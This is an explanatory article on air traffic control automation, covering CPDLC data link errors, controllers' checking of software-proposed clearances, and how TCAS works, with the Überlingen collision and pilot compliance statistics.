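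An average response time is little help to a controller who needs an answer now, because a few replies take much longer. In Kuala Lumpur's airspace, 4.4 percent of exchanges in the first half of 2025 took more than 180 seconds, but the network alone took more than 120 seconds in only 1 percent. So in at least 3.4 percent of exchanges, the crew took more than a minute to answer. The monitoring report gives no reason for these delays, but the pilots may have been talking to someone else, checking the weather or eating. Performance improved in the second half of the year.

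Urgent instructions remain spoken because a controller on the radio knows within seconds whether the crew has heard, and can call again at once. After sending a text message, the controller can't tell whether the crew is considering it or hasn't seen it. EUROCONTROL gives rates of climb and descent as examples of time-critical instructions that controllers still speak. It says controllers also use voice when networks are slow, when there are technical restrictions on the ground, or when an aircraft is about to level off and a quick call would let it keep climbing. L3Harris tells American crews to ask by voice if they need to avoid weather urgently.

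### Which errors disappear, and which new ones appear?

CPDLC helps prevent three familiar mistakes. A crew can reread a number instead of relying on what they heard. A clearance for one aircraft does not reach another with a similar call sign, provided the crew logged on under the right flight number. Pilots who can load the route don't have to type its waypoints. These benefits are hard to count because people don't report mistakes they avoided.

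The new errors do appear in reports. The most basic is misunderstanding what kind of message has arrived. Crews have read CLEARED TO R VIA P Q as permission to fly straight to R. The format makes this mistake more likely, because some cockpits show only CLEARED TO R VIA ROUTE CLEARANCE until a pilot presses LOAD to reveal P and Q. A similar message, CLEARED ROUTE CLEARANCE, looks like confirmation of the route in the original flight plan, but it gives a new route. ICAO recommended a clearer display in the second edition of its manual, with the route before the destination, but some existing aircraft may never get it, according to the extract from NAV CANADA.

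Pilots can also overlook part of a message. *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) growing pains*, from the British confidential reporting programme CHIRP, reprints an American pilot's account of a message that gave a new route to the waypoint LEV and left the rest unchanged. The pilot missed the part that contained the new route.

Some Airbus aircraft display REMINDER and NO ATC REPLY in turn when a pilot's request has gone unanswered for seven and a half minutes. According to L3Harris, pilots have mistaken these messages for approval and changed their path without a clearance.

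According to the ICAO bulletin, conditional clearances, which take effect at a later time or place, have a disproportionately high error rate. In its example, a crew at flight level 370 received a message at 11:33 to stay there, climb to 390 at 12:05 and be level by 12:15. The crew replied WILCO. A minute later, an automatic report from the aircraft showed it was already climbing, 31 minutes early. The flight level and the reply were correct, but the crew had missed the condition.

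Loading a clearance can introduce errors. Different waypoints can share a name, and L3Harris reports that some flight management systems on the 737 and on business jets have picked the wrong one. In its example, an aircraft cleared direct to IOW gets the IOW nearest to it, not the one on its route. According to NAV CANADA, if the ground system sends the wrong coordinates with a familiar name, some aircraft create a new waypoint at those coordinates and fly to it. Over the Atlantic, some displays drop the minutes from a latitude, so points at 58° and 58°30′ north can have the same label although they are 30 nautical miles apart.

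In all these cases the software accepts the route, and only a pilot who compares it with the map or checks the full coordinates will notice that it is wrong. When pilots use the LOAD button instead of typing the route, their mistake is failing to catch a wrong waypoint rather than mistyping one. They may also check a loaded waypoint less carefully than one they have just typed, because it looks more convincing.

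### What the Atlantic figures show

The North Atlantic has the best figures, because a central agency collects error reports from its control centres. ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2025) counts 661 events in 2025, or about one for every 3,600 flight hours. The total is 38 percent higher than in 2024 and includes deviations that controllers prevented. Among the events that added to the risk of collision, the most common cause was poor coordination between control centres. The most common mistake by crews was failing to act on a CPDLC message or, less often, acting on it wrongly.

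Mismatches between the original flight plan and the current clearance contributed to 39 percent of all events, or about 258. In 90 percent of those, roughly 232, a controller intervened before the aircraft left its cleared route. In the other 26 or so, the aircraft deviated. By the time controllers caught the mistakes, the crews had received the clearance and in many cases accepted it without catching the mistakes themselves.

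Much of the increase came from Gander, the Canadian centre that controls the western part of the ocean. In December 2024 it stopped issuing each flight a separate clearance for the crossing. Crews were to fly their existing route unless Gander sent them a change by CPDLC. The American business aviation association (NBAA, 2026) says Gander reported 475 lateral errors in 2025, up 71 percent. NBAA's total for all categories is 600, below the annual report's 661.

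Gander went back to spoken route changes in May 2025 but did not bring back the separate clearances. The annual report says that the problems were addressed and that Gander's reports returned to normal in the last six months of the year. This suggests that the text messages caused more of the trouble than the missing clearances did, though the improvement may also have come from crews getting used to the new procedure.

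The fault lay at least partly in how the ground system built the messages. Some route changes ended at a waypoint not connected to the rest of the flight plan, which left a gap in the flight management system that the crew had to close by hand (OPSGROUP, 2026). NAV CANADA changed the messages so that each new route ends at a waypoint already in the plan, and scheduled the messages to return on 2 July 2026. The change should remove the gaps, but it won't stop a crew from sending WILCO too soon.

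The American programme publishes less. L3Harris says in a newsletter that about 25 percent of CPDLC issues are failures to respond to certain messages, after which controllers have to use the radio. It does not give the number of issues or messages, so there is no error rate to compare with voice. The newsletter also says that New York and Washington centres had temporarily switched off CPDLC clearances to aircraft in cruise and route requests from crews, and expected to fix the problem during 2026.

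### How the ground checks what the pilots set

Ground systems can now check some of this without asking the crew. Many airliners' transponders, the devices that answer radar with an aircraft's identity and height, also send the height the pilots have selected. If the controller cleared A to 370 and a pilot sets 390, ground software can compare the two numbers and warn the controller before A climbs through 370. This check can catch errors that a read-back misses, because pilots sometimes say one number and set another.

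Checking a route takes more data. ADS-C is a data link by which an aircraft reports its position and planned path to the ground under an agreed contract. Newer aircraft can use it to send a list of the waypoints ahead, with predicted heights and times, directly from the flight management system. If a pilot has accepted the route through P and Q but not activated it, the list still shows the aircraft going straight to R.

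Maastricht began using these reports in June 2022, according to CANSO's *EUROCONTROL MUAC and Indra launch the world’s most advanced controller-pilot communication system* (2022). ATC Network's *MUAC starts operational use of ATN Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Contract (ADS-C)* lists automatic route checks among the benefits. Controllers can also see the aircraft's own prediction of where its climb will end, which gives them a better idea of its climb performance. That would help with A, whose weight the controller knows only roughly.

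In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx assigns selected height as the check for a climb or descent sent by CPDLC, and the planned path as the check for a route change. His slides describe this as closing the loop between ground and air. The checks are part of the plans for ARGOS, the prototype that would send some clearances automatically. ARGOS would need them even more because no controller would be watching each exchange.

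Over the Atlantic the route check is slower and relies on the crew. The FAA's January 2026 notice, *Failure to Promptly/Correctly Load Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) Route Uplinks*, describes the check at Gander. About five minutes after receiving WILCO, the centre sends CONFIRM ASSIGNED ROUTE, and the crew use the flight management system (FMS) to fill in the reply. If they have not loaded the new route, "the FMS spits out the current route instead," said Richard Boll of NBAA. The mismatch then alerts the controller.

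These alerts correctly show that the crew has accepted one route while the aircraft is set to fly another, which is what the query is meant to find. They do distract controllers, and the FAA treats them mainly as a burden. The annual safety report credits the query, and a rule that crews report their next two waypoints, with preventing deviations. OPSGROUP reports that performance over the Atlantic had already improved in the second half of 2019, after controllers got tools that compared the cleared level with the selected one and checked assigned routes. Other changes could also have contributed to that improvement.

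The checks miss some errors. The crew that climbed 31 minutes early had presumably selected 390, the correct height, so a simple comparison of numbers would not have caught the mistake. Only a report that the aircraft had started to climb revealed it. Comparing the selected height with the clearance also can't reveal an error in the clearance itself. For example, if the controller meant 370 but sent 380, and the pilots set 380, the numbers match.

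### Trajectory-based operations

European planners want aircraft and air traffic control to work from the same predicted path. In trajectory-based operations, the aircraft shares its planned path, and controllers change that path well ahead instead of issuing a series of separate headings and levels. *A fundamental shift away from tactical voice clearances*, from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's air traffic research partnership, describes one part of this, software that would help controllers propose clearances with several elements, covering both route and height. Controllers in a sector further along the route could propose a change while the aircraft was still in an earlier sector.

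For aircraft A, the climb to 370 could then be part of a message that arrives before A enters the sector where it would meet B. The slowness of CPDLC would hardly matter, because nobody would need an answer within two minutes. But the messages would be longer and include more conditions, and crews already misread messages like that most. So the plan makes sense only if the aircraft can load the whole clearance and the ground can check the result. SESAR lists this work at technology readiness level 2, which means it is still a concept on paper.

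### Which manual steps could go now?

Several steps between an approved clearance and the autopilot no longer need a person, at least technically.

| Manual step | What can replace it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The controller composes the message | Ground software can build it from the chosen solution | Nothing technical |
| The crew repeats the height and the controller listens | The ground compares the selected height with the clearance | Selected-height data from every aircraft |
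| A pilot types the waypoints | LOAD | The ability to load on many aircraft in Europe, and some arrival procedures |
| A pilot fills in a speed or route report | The flight management system fills it in | Nothing technical, though a pilot still presses SEND |
| A pilot sets the new height | The aircraft could pass the number to the autopilot | An approved connection on types such as the 737 and A320 |
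| A pilot activates the new route | The aircraft could activate it after loading | A reliable automatic check for gaps, wrong waypoints and missing arrivals |

Setting the height looks easier to automate than activating a route. It takes a single number, the transponder can report the result within seconds, and some autopilots already follow climb and descent orders from TCAS without a pilot's input. Activating a route automatically is riskier because the wrong IOW loads just as easily as the right one. A computer could catch that error by checking that the waypoint is on the existing route, but someone would first have to specify and test such a check for each kind of fault that pilots now look for.

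Neither change would replace the crew's judgment about whether to accept a clearance. The flight management system can calculate whether A is light enough for 370, but CPDLC does not send the controller A's weather radar picture. Removing the crew's reply would also not make the link fast enough for urgent instructions everywhere. Under RCP 240, the 95 percent limit would fall from 180 seconds to 120, still four times as long as the radio call in A's example.

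## Do the people who approve catch the software's errors?

An approver can fail by accepting a bad proposal or by refusing a good one. Suppose software proposes that aircraft A climb to flight level 370 to avoid aircraft B, but a third aircraft is about to cross at that level. The software doesn't know this because nobody entered the third aircraft's new heading. A controller who approves the climb has accepted a bad proposal. Refusing the climb when 370 is free is also a failure, though it looks harmless, because the conflict with B remains and the controller has less time to find another solution.

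Researchers call the habits behind the first failure complacency and automation bias. Complacency means checking automation too little because it has usually been right. Automation bias means relying on the software's output instead of looking at the evidence. It can lead a controller to act on a wrong proposal, or to overlook a conflict because the probe gave no warning.

An acceptance rate, such as the 86 percent Delta reported for SMART, can't show how often either failure happens. To find out whether people catch errors, an experimenter has to know which proposals were wrong, so most of the evidence comes from simulators.

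### Why a checker's skill fades

Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic argument for doubting that people can check automation well in *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial process control but includes some examples from the cockpit. She argued that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. They then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and the job of watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

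Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of watching automation, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, yet will have to take over when something unusual is already happening.

Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The same could happen in air traffic control. Today's en-route controllers learned to resolve conflicts themselves, but controllers who start after software has taken over that task will have had much less practice.

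Operators also need to know what is happening now. Bainbridge noted that some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Anyone who has to step in quickly has much less information. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, adds that some people take much longer than average to understand a situation and act on it, especially under stress. A takeover time that suits the average controller will therefore be too short for some.

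Bainbridge's best-known claim is that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. This applies best to a person supervising software that acts alone. A controller who accepts or rejects twenty proposals an hour has plenty to do, but could press "accept" without taking in the proposal. Bainbridge gives a similar example, in which managers make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but the operators write down the numbers without noticing what they are.

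Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes better decisions because it can weigh more factors than a person, it is impossible for the person to check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. This objection is weaker for a single clearance than for a large plan. A controller approving A's climb needs to know that it is safe, not that it is better than every possible turn and change of speed. The objection is much harder to answer for a traffic manager reviewing a set of reroutes two hours ahead.

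*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to her essay, defends the variability of human performance. It argues that specialists tend to treat this variability as a liability to remove or control, although few of their own solutions would work without it. A controller who rejects a proposal may be making a mistake or may have information that the software lacks, and nobody can tell which from the rejection alone.

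### When the aid is wrong

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers with an aid for detecting conflicts. The experiments simulated free flight, in which pilots choose their own heading, height and speed and have the main responsibility for staying clear of nearby aircraft. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

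This is what one would expect if the controllers had become complacent. But the result concerns a single conflict, and under free flight the controllers did not direct the traffic as they do today. A controller who has issued every clearance in a sector may have a better idea of where the aircraft are going, and may notice sooner that the aid has missed something.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found much the same in simulated airspace where only some of the aircraft were free to manoeuvre. Controllers detected more conflicts, and sooner, with a reliable aid than by hand. With an imperfect aid, their performance fell significantly. They did marginally worse when the aid tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to give false alarms. A false alarm at least prompts the controller to check two aircraft,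 which a missed conflict does not.

Like a false alarm, a wrong proposal appears on the screen and someone has to respond to it, so it should be easier to catch than a conflict the probe has missed. But the controller may check only the two aircraft in the proposal and overlook the third one at flight level 370.

An aid can make people worse at catching its errors and still improve safety overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controllers working alone detect 90 percent of conflicts. With the aid, they detect 99 percent when it is right but 70 percent when it is wrong. If the aid is wrong about one conflict in 100, they detect 98.7 percent overall. Controllers would do better without the aid only if it were wrong about more than roughly 31 percent of conflicts.

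This may explain why some researchers are more positive about imperfect aids. Metzger and Parasuraman's second experiment looked at a conflict that the aid handled badly, but an aid's overall value also depends on how often it is right. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* tested 24 participants with a system that proposed solutions as well as giving alerts and, judging by its title, found a benefit. The overall effect should matter most to a control centre deciding whether to buy an aid, but a centre deciding whether it can rely on the controller to stop a bad clearance needs to know what happens when the aid is wrong.

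Checking also takes attention away from other work, even when the software works as intended. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, investigated why aircraft lost separation over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 although the conflict detection tool was working as designed. Their eye-tracking study suggests that the more time controllers spend examining the tool's potential conflicts, the less time they have to scan the traffic themselves. If so, requiring controllers to check every proposal carefully could improve those checks but make controllers more likely to miss something elsewhere in the sector.

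### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Researchers have paid less attention to the rejection of good proposals. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) reports an experiment he ran with Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst to find out whether controllers reject a computer's advice because it comes from a computer, or because the computer solves conflicts differently from them. "Strategic conformance" is their term for how closely the computer's way of solving a conflict matches the controller's.

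The researchers used the controllers' own solutions because no algorithm could be relied on to resolve conflicts the way a particular controller would. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland took part, with an average of two and a half years' experience. Twelve worked in en-route control, three were trainees near the end of their training, and one worked in a tower. In the first week they resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios. All the aircraft were at the same level and had to stay there, so the controllers could only turn them or change their speed.

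In the fourth week the same controllers worked through the scenarios again, with proposals from what they believed was automation. Half of the proposals were replays of the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest were a colleague's different but also safe solution. The researchers rotated the traffic picture and renamed the entry and exit points, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

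| Proposals | Accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own earlier solution | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds |
| All proposals in heavy traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 seconds |
| All proposals in light traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 seconds |

The controllers clearly preferred their own solutions, yet they rejected a quarter of them, 64 out of 256. (Those counts don't quite fit the description of the experiment, since 16 runs for each of 16 controllers would give only 128 replays. The percentages are what matter here.)

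A general dislike of computers does not seem to explain the rejections. In a follow-up, Westin told five experienced controllers that some proposals came from a person and others from automation. The controllers slightly favoured the human adviser in a questionnaire but not in their simulator decisions, though five people are too few to rule out a modest bias.

Westin found a better clue when he examined how consistently controllers had solved the same conflict by hand. Controllers disagreed with one another, but each usually made the same broad choice, such as which aircraft should pass behind the other. The details varied, including the direction and size of the turn. A proposal can therefore follow a controller's usual strategy and still look wrong to that controller at the time.

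Every proposal in the main experiment was safe, and the researchers told the controllers that each would resolve its conflict. The acceptance rates therefore measure preference and don't directly measure how well controllers catch errors. The higher acceptance rate in heavy traffic is still worrying. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure may not have evaluated the proposals fully. Several controllers said that when they were busy, the display made them reactive and they cut their assessment short. They may also have accepted more help because they needed it more. If some proposals had been unsafe, the researchers could have seen which explanation was right.

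The experiment also compared approval with veto. In some runs a proposal took effect only if the controller accepted it within 15 seconds, and in others it took effect after 15 seconds unless the controller rejected it. The researchers detected no difference between the two. But controllers seldom let the time run out, so the result provides little evidence about what happens when a controller is busy with another aircraft and never looks at the proposal.

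Westin warns that matching software to the individual can raise acceptance and trust regardless of how well the software performs. Making every proposal look like the controller's own work would reduce needless rejections, but would probably also make bad proposals harder to spot.

### Two checks in numbers

None of these results shows how often a controller would approve an unsafe proposal when such proposals are rare. If one in 1,000 were unsafe, a set of 512 would contain about 0.5 unsafe proposals on average. Experimenters therefore have to make errors much more common than in service, which probably keeps participants more alert than they would be at work.

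A simple model shows why the missing number matters. All the figures in it are invented. One proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, the controller misses 20 percent of the unsafe ones, and the pilot, who lacks the traffic picture, catches 10 percent of those that remain. The chance that an unsafe proposal gets through is

p × m₁ × m₂ = 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.00018

or about one in 5,600. Here p is the share of proposals that are unsafe and m₁ is the share of those that the controller misses. The last factor, m₂, is the share of the controller's misses that the pilot also misses. It is not the pilot's miss rate for unsafe proposals in general, because the controller will already have stopped the obvious ones.

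If the second check were as good as the first and independent of it, m₂ would be 0.2, and only one in 25,000 of all proposals would be unsafe and still get through. But two people looking at the same display often miss the same things. If the second person misses half of what the first one missed, the figure rises to one in 10,000.

The crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013 shows how badly this kind of redundancy can fail. According to the accident report that Sheridan quotes, the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, had changed to a mode in which it did not control airspeed. The pilot flying, the pilot monitoring and an observer all failed to notice, because the same complicated automation had confused them all. The aircraft became too low and then too slow, and it struck the sea wall short of the runway.

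Two approvals are more useful when they check different things. In the model, 200 unsafe proposals out of every million get past the controller. Suppose 175 of these would put the aircraft too close to other traffic, which the pilot can't see, and the other 25 would send it into a storm or to a level it is too heavy to reach. The pilot's 10 percent could then be 20 of those 25 and none of the traffic errors. A second controller might catch 80 percent of the 175 traffic errors but none of the other 25.

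| Who checks the software's proposals | Unsafe ones that get through, per million | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One controller | 200 | 5,000 |
| One controller and the pilot | 180 | 5,600 |
| Two controllers | 60 | 17,000 |
| Two controllers and the pilot | 40 | 25,000 |

The pilot's check removes four out of five storm and weight errors, which neither controller can see, but these are a small share of the total. A second controller removes far more errors in this example because most of them involve traffic. If better software eliminated the traffic errors, most of the remaining errors would involve storms and weight, and the pilot's check would matter more than the second controller's. A data link that gave the ground the aircraft's weight and weather radar picture could reverse that again.

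A control centre also has to count the safe proposals that controllers reject. Suppose they reject a quarter of them, as the Shannon controllers did with their own solutions. Out of a million proposals, they would reject 800 unsafe ones and about 250,000 safe ones, and would have to replace them all. If more than about one in 313 of the replacements were unsafe, the controllers would introduce more errors than they removed. If they rejected only 5 percent of safe proposals, the threshold would be one in 63. These thresholds are too strict, because a conflict probe would catch some of the controllers' mistakes, but the value of approval still depends on how safe the replacements are.

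The assumption of one unsafe proposal in 1,000 could also be far off. Drogoul and Palanque (2024), in *Collaboration with Automation*, urge caution about machine learning and give the example of an image recognition system that looks for debris on runways. Its best accuracy was about 94 percent. It found 1,566 objects, missed 215 (about 12 percent of the real ones) and reported 134 that weren't there. Spotting debris is a different task from resolving conflicts, but people would soon learn to distrust software that was wrong so often. Better software is harder to check, because at one error in 1,000, a controller who handled 20 proposals an hour would meet an unsafe one about every 50 hours, after accepting hundreds of good ones.

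### What could improve the check?

The most popular remedy is to show the controller the software's reasons. Bainbridge argued that if people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and a pace they can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. Otherwise a person who disagrees can't find the step where the disagreement begins.

Westin tested two displays with nine trainee controllers. The simpler one marked which headings were safe for an aircraft at its current speed. The fuller one gave more information about how the conflicting aircraft related to each other. The trainees understood the fuller display better and, when using it, more often resolved conflicts by changing speed, alone or with a turn. Parasuraman and Metzger (2005), in *Integrated Automation Enhances Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection Performance Under Free Flight*,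 reported better conflict detection with integrated automation. They had expected a more transparent visual aid to help by reducing the need to search the screen.

In both experiments the display gave controllers facts about the traffic that they could check, which is more useful than an argument for the proposal. For aircraft A, a good display would show the predicted distance to every aircraft near flight level 370 and the weight the software assumed. A message saying that 370 is the most efficient conflict-free level would give the controller nothing to check. Neither experiment shows that controllers with a better display reject more unsafe proposals, so the case for showing reasons is promising but incomplete.

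Another remedy is to offer several options. Eurocontrol's CORA project planned to give controllers an ordered list of solutions based on what groups of controllers had chosen before. Since controllers disagree about how to resolve the same conflict, a list should reduce needless rejections. It would do less to stop unsafe proposals, because every option would depend on the same prediction. If the software has the wrong weight for aircraft A, the climbs to flight levels 360, 370 and 380 could all be too slow. A busy controller may also take the first option on the list.

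Asking controllers to decide before they see the proposal would make their judgment more independent and keep them in practice. Bainbridge thought people who follow advice react more slowly and get no practice in thinking for themselves. But she also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with the computer's help, because operators made the decisions anyway and then had the extra work of checking the computer. A rule that controllers must decide first would force them to do both. They might have time if the software proposed A's climb at minute 2, but hardly at minute 5, and in either case the software would save them little effort.

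Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. For controllers, this could mean resolving some conflicts without proposals when traffic is light. It would help preserve their skill, but it wouldn't stop them from approving proposals too quickly for the rest of the shift.

The last remedy is to insert known errors. Airport security software already adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells the screeners whether they spotted them. In air traffic control, the software could occasionally propose an unsafe clearance and block it if the controller accepted. With one inserted error per 100 proposals, a controller handling 20 an hour would see one every five hours. The control centre could then measure what share of these errors each controller misses and use the result in the model in place of the invented 20 percent.

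Bainbridge opposed artificially raising the rate of computer failure because operators would stop trusting the system. Rovira and Parasuraman's results give her some support, because controllers who had worked with imperfect automation felt more confident about doing without it than those who had worked with a reliable aid. Some loss of trust might be healthy in people who approve too readily, but it could also lead to more needless rejections. Examining fake proposals would also take controllers' attention away from real aircraft.

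A simulator avoids that danger, but people in it know they are being tested, and it can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

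## What happened where an approval was already removed?

Simulator experiments can't show what happens over years of real flying. Four changes in aviation give some idea. TCAS took the controller out of the last seconds before a collision. Runway status lights warn pilots without waiting for a controller. An FAA system called LAANC approves many small-drone flights automatically. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS moved part of the tail without asking the pilots. (Airlines also did away with the flight engineer, but that removed a crew member rather than one particular approval.)

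### How TCAS works out its order

Before TCAS, a controller who saw two aircraft about to collide had to call one of them by radio. If the controller missed the danger, the pilots could only look out of the window for the other aircraft.

TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. It times the replies to get the distance and reads the height that each aircraft reports. It does not use ground radar, flight plans or clearances.

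TCAS measures danger mainly in time. Its basic estimate of the time to closest approach is

τ = r / c

where r is the distance between the two aircraft and c is the speed at which that distance is shrinking. According to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, a first warning of traffic comes at most 48 seconds before the closest approach. In cruise the order itself, the resolution advisory, comes when the estimate falls to about 35 seconds. If aircraft A and B were on an exact collision course, closing at 658 knots, they would then be 6.4 miles apart. The controller's 5-mile minimum would still be intact.

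The estimate is exact only for a collision course. The real A and B would miss each other by 2.9 miles, and their τ falls to about 32 seconds and then rises again. Based on τ alone, TCAS would treat that pass as a threat. Current versions have a filter that is meant to suppress the order when the aircraft will pass well apart horizontally.

Slow closure causes the opposite problem. Two aircraft flying almost parallel, a mile apart and closing at 30 knots, have a τ of two minutes, but a small turn by either could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore uses a modified estimate:

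modified τ = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

D is a protected distance, about 1.1 miles in cruise, so the parallel pair already counts as a threat. Kuchar (2006), of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, explains that D was meant to set a lower limit on the time to collision in case one aircraft accelerates towards the other.

TCAS then checks height by extending both vertical paths in straight lines and calculating the gap between them at the earlier and later estimates of when the aircraft will meet. It uses the smaller gap to determine whether to issue an order, and counts the gap as zero if the paths cross between those times. Because TCAS doesn't have the clearances, it projects a continued climb even when a fast-climbing aircraft is about to level off 1,000 feet below another one. It may then order a level-off that the crew was already planning.

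To choose between a climb and a descent, TCAS predicts the result of each. The prediction assumes that the pilot starts to respond after 5 seconds and accelerates the aircraft up or down at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity until it reaches 1,500 feet a minute. An aircraft in level flight that is told to climb 35 seconds before the closest approach would gain about 710 feet. Each extra second of delay reduces the gain by 25 feet. TCAS is designed to produce a vertical gap of 300 to 700 feet, which is enough to avoid a collision but less than the controller's minimum.

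If both aircraft have TCAS, the first to select a direction sends it to the other by data link, and the other must select the opposite one. If both select at the same moment and their selections conflict, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its selection.

The best reason for letting TCAS override the controller is that TCAS pairs its instructions to the two aircraft. A controller who tells one aircraft to descend doesn't know that TCAS has just told the other to descend too. The controller also has older data, because ground radar updates only every several seconds, and needs much of the remaining time to speak and be understood.

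### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

The worst result of mixing the two kinds of order was a collision over southern Germany between a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots flying from Bergamo to Brussels. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official account by Germany's accident investigators, gives the sequence to the second, in UTC.

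At about 21:15, one of the two controllers on night duty at Zurich went to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The other controller had to cover two workstations with different radio frequencies. Technicians were working on the system, so the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were out from 21:23. The visual alarm for imminent conflicts was also off, and the controller didn't know it.

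At 21:26 he cleared the Boeing to climb to flight level 360, as its captain had asked. The Tupolev's crew called him at 21:30, also flying at level 360. The two paths crossed almost at a right angle, but over the next few minutes he paid more attention to a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen. The backup telephone he needed for that flight had failed. At 21:33:24 an alarm about the Tupolev and the Boeing alerted a controller in Karlsruhe, who tried to ring Zurich and couldn't get through.

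| Time | Seconds left | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to flight level 350 |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | The Tupolev starts down. TCAS orders it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:34:58 | 34 | The Boeing's captain disconnects the autopilot and descends |
| 21:34:59 | 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says TCAS is ordering a climb. The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
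| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, then reports the other aircraft on the wrong side |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent. The controller doesn't take it in |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot objects again |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

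All 71 people died. The Boeing's captain followed the order within about two seconds, even though his copilot was out of his seat when it came. Five people were in the Tupolev's cockpit, and one of them twice pointed out the right answer, but this made no difference.

Both aircraft had descended 1,110 feet from 36,000 feet. Either the controller's late instruction to the Tupolev or TCAS's order to the Boeing would have been enough if the other aircraft had stayed level. They collided because the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller while the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS.

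The Tupolev crew had some basis in the rules for following the controller instead of TCAS. The wording of their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. Regulators had authorized TCAS to issue orders without clearly suspending the controller's authority while a TCAS order was in effect.

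There had been warnings before the accident. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS order to climb. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), from the month of the accident, describes another conflict, in which a controller told a Boeing 737 to descend and, a few seconds later, TCAS told the oncoming aircraft to descend too.

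BFU asked ICAO in October 2002 to require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever the controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. ICAO tightened its rules in 2003. In 2004 BFU added that pilots should never manoeuvre against an advisory, and asked for a data link to show advisories to controllers. It also told the Swiss regulator to ensure that Zurich always had at least two controllers on active duty. A later version of TCAS, 7.1, is better at reversing its advisories when one of the aircraft moves the wrong way.

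### Do pilots follow the order?

Collisions are too rare to show how well the new rule works. On a chart by Katz (2025), the ten-year average since 1970 never exceeds 0.1 mid-air collisions per million flight hours. Radar recordings of resolution advisories give far more data.

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined a year of such recordings from the busiest part of Europe. In more than nine million flight hours there were 1,256 initial advisories, or about one for every 7,200 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one roughly every nine years, which is an extreme case of Bainbridge's problem of fading skill.

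The two Eurocontrol researchers measured each aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the order. By the strict industry standard, only 38 percent of pilots had followed it correctly. But a pilot who reacts within the permitted 5 seconds may not reach the required speed by then. When the researchers allowed for this, the figure rose to 55 percent. The table gives the second method's totals for each type of order.

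| Order | Number | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb or descend | 270 | 31% | 39% | 23% | 3% | 3% |
| Level off | 759 | 63% | 28% | 4% | Under 1% | 5% |
| All | 1,029 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

The method matters even more for the most alarming result, the share of crews who manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the TCAS instruction. The controllers' federation (IFATCA) and the pilots' federation warned in *TCAS Needs Your Help!* that this share was 34 percent. That figure comes from the strict method, which Michalski and Drozdowski think may count too many opposite responses. An aircraft that was climbing fast and had not yet levelled off could be counted as an opposite response. When crews are allowed time to react, the share is 1 percent.

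Even with the better method, pilots correctly followed less than a third of TCAS orders to climb or descend, and nearly a quarter got no measurable response. When TCAS changed or strengthened an order, pilots reacted incorrectly more than half the time. Airline crews generally did better than cargo, business and military crews.

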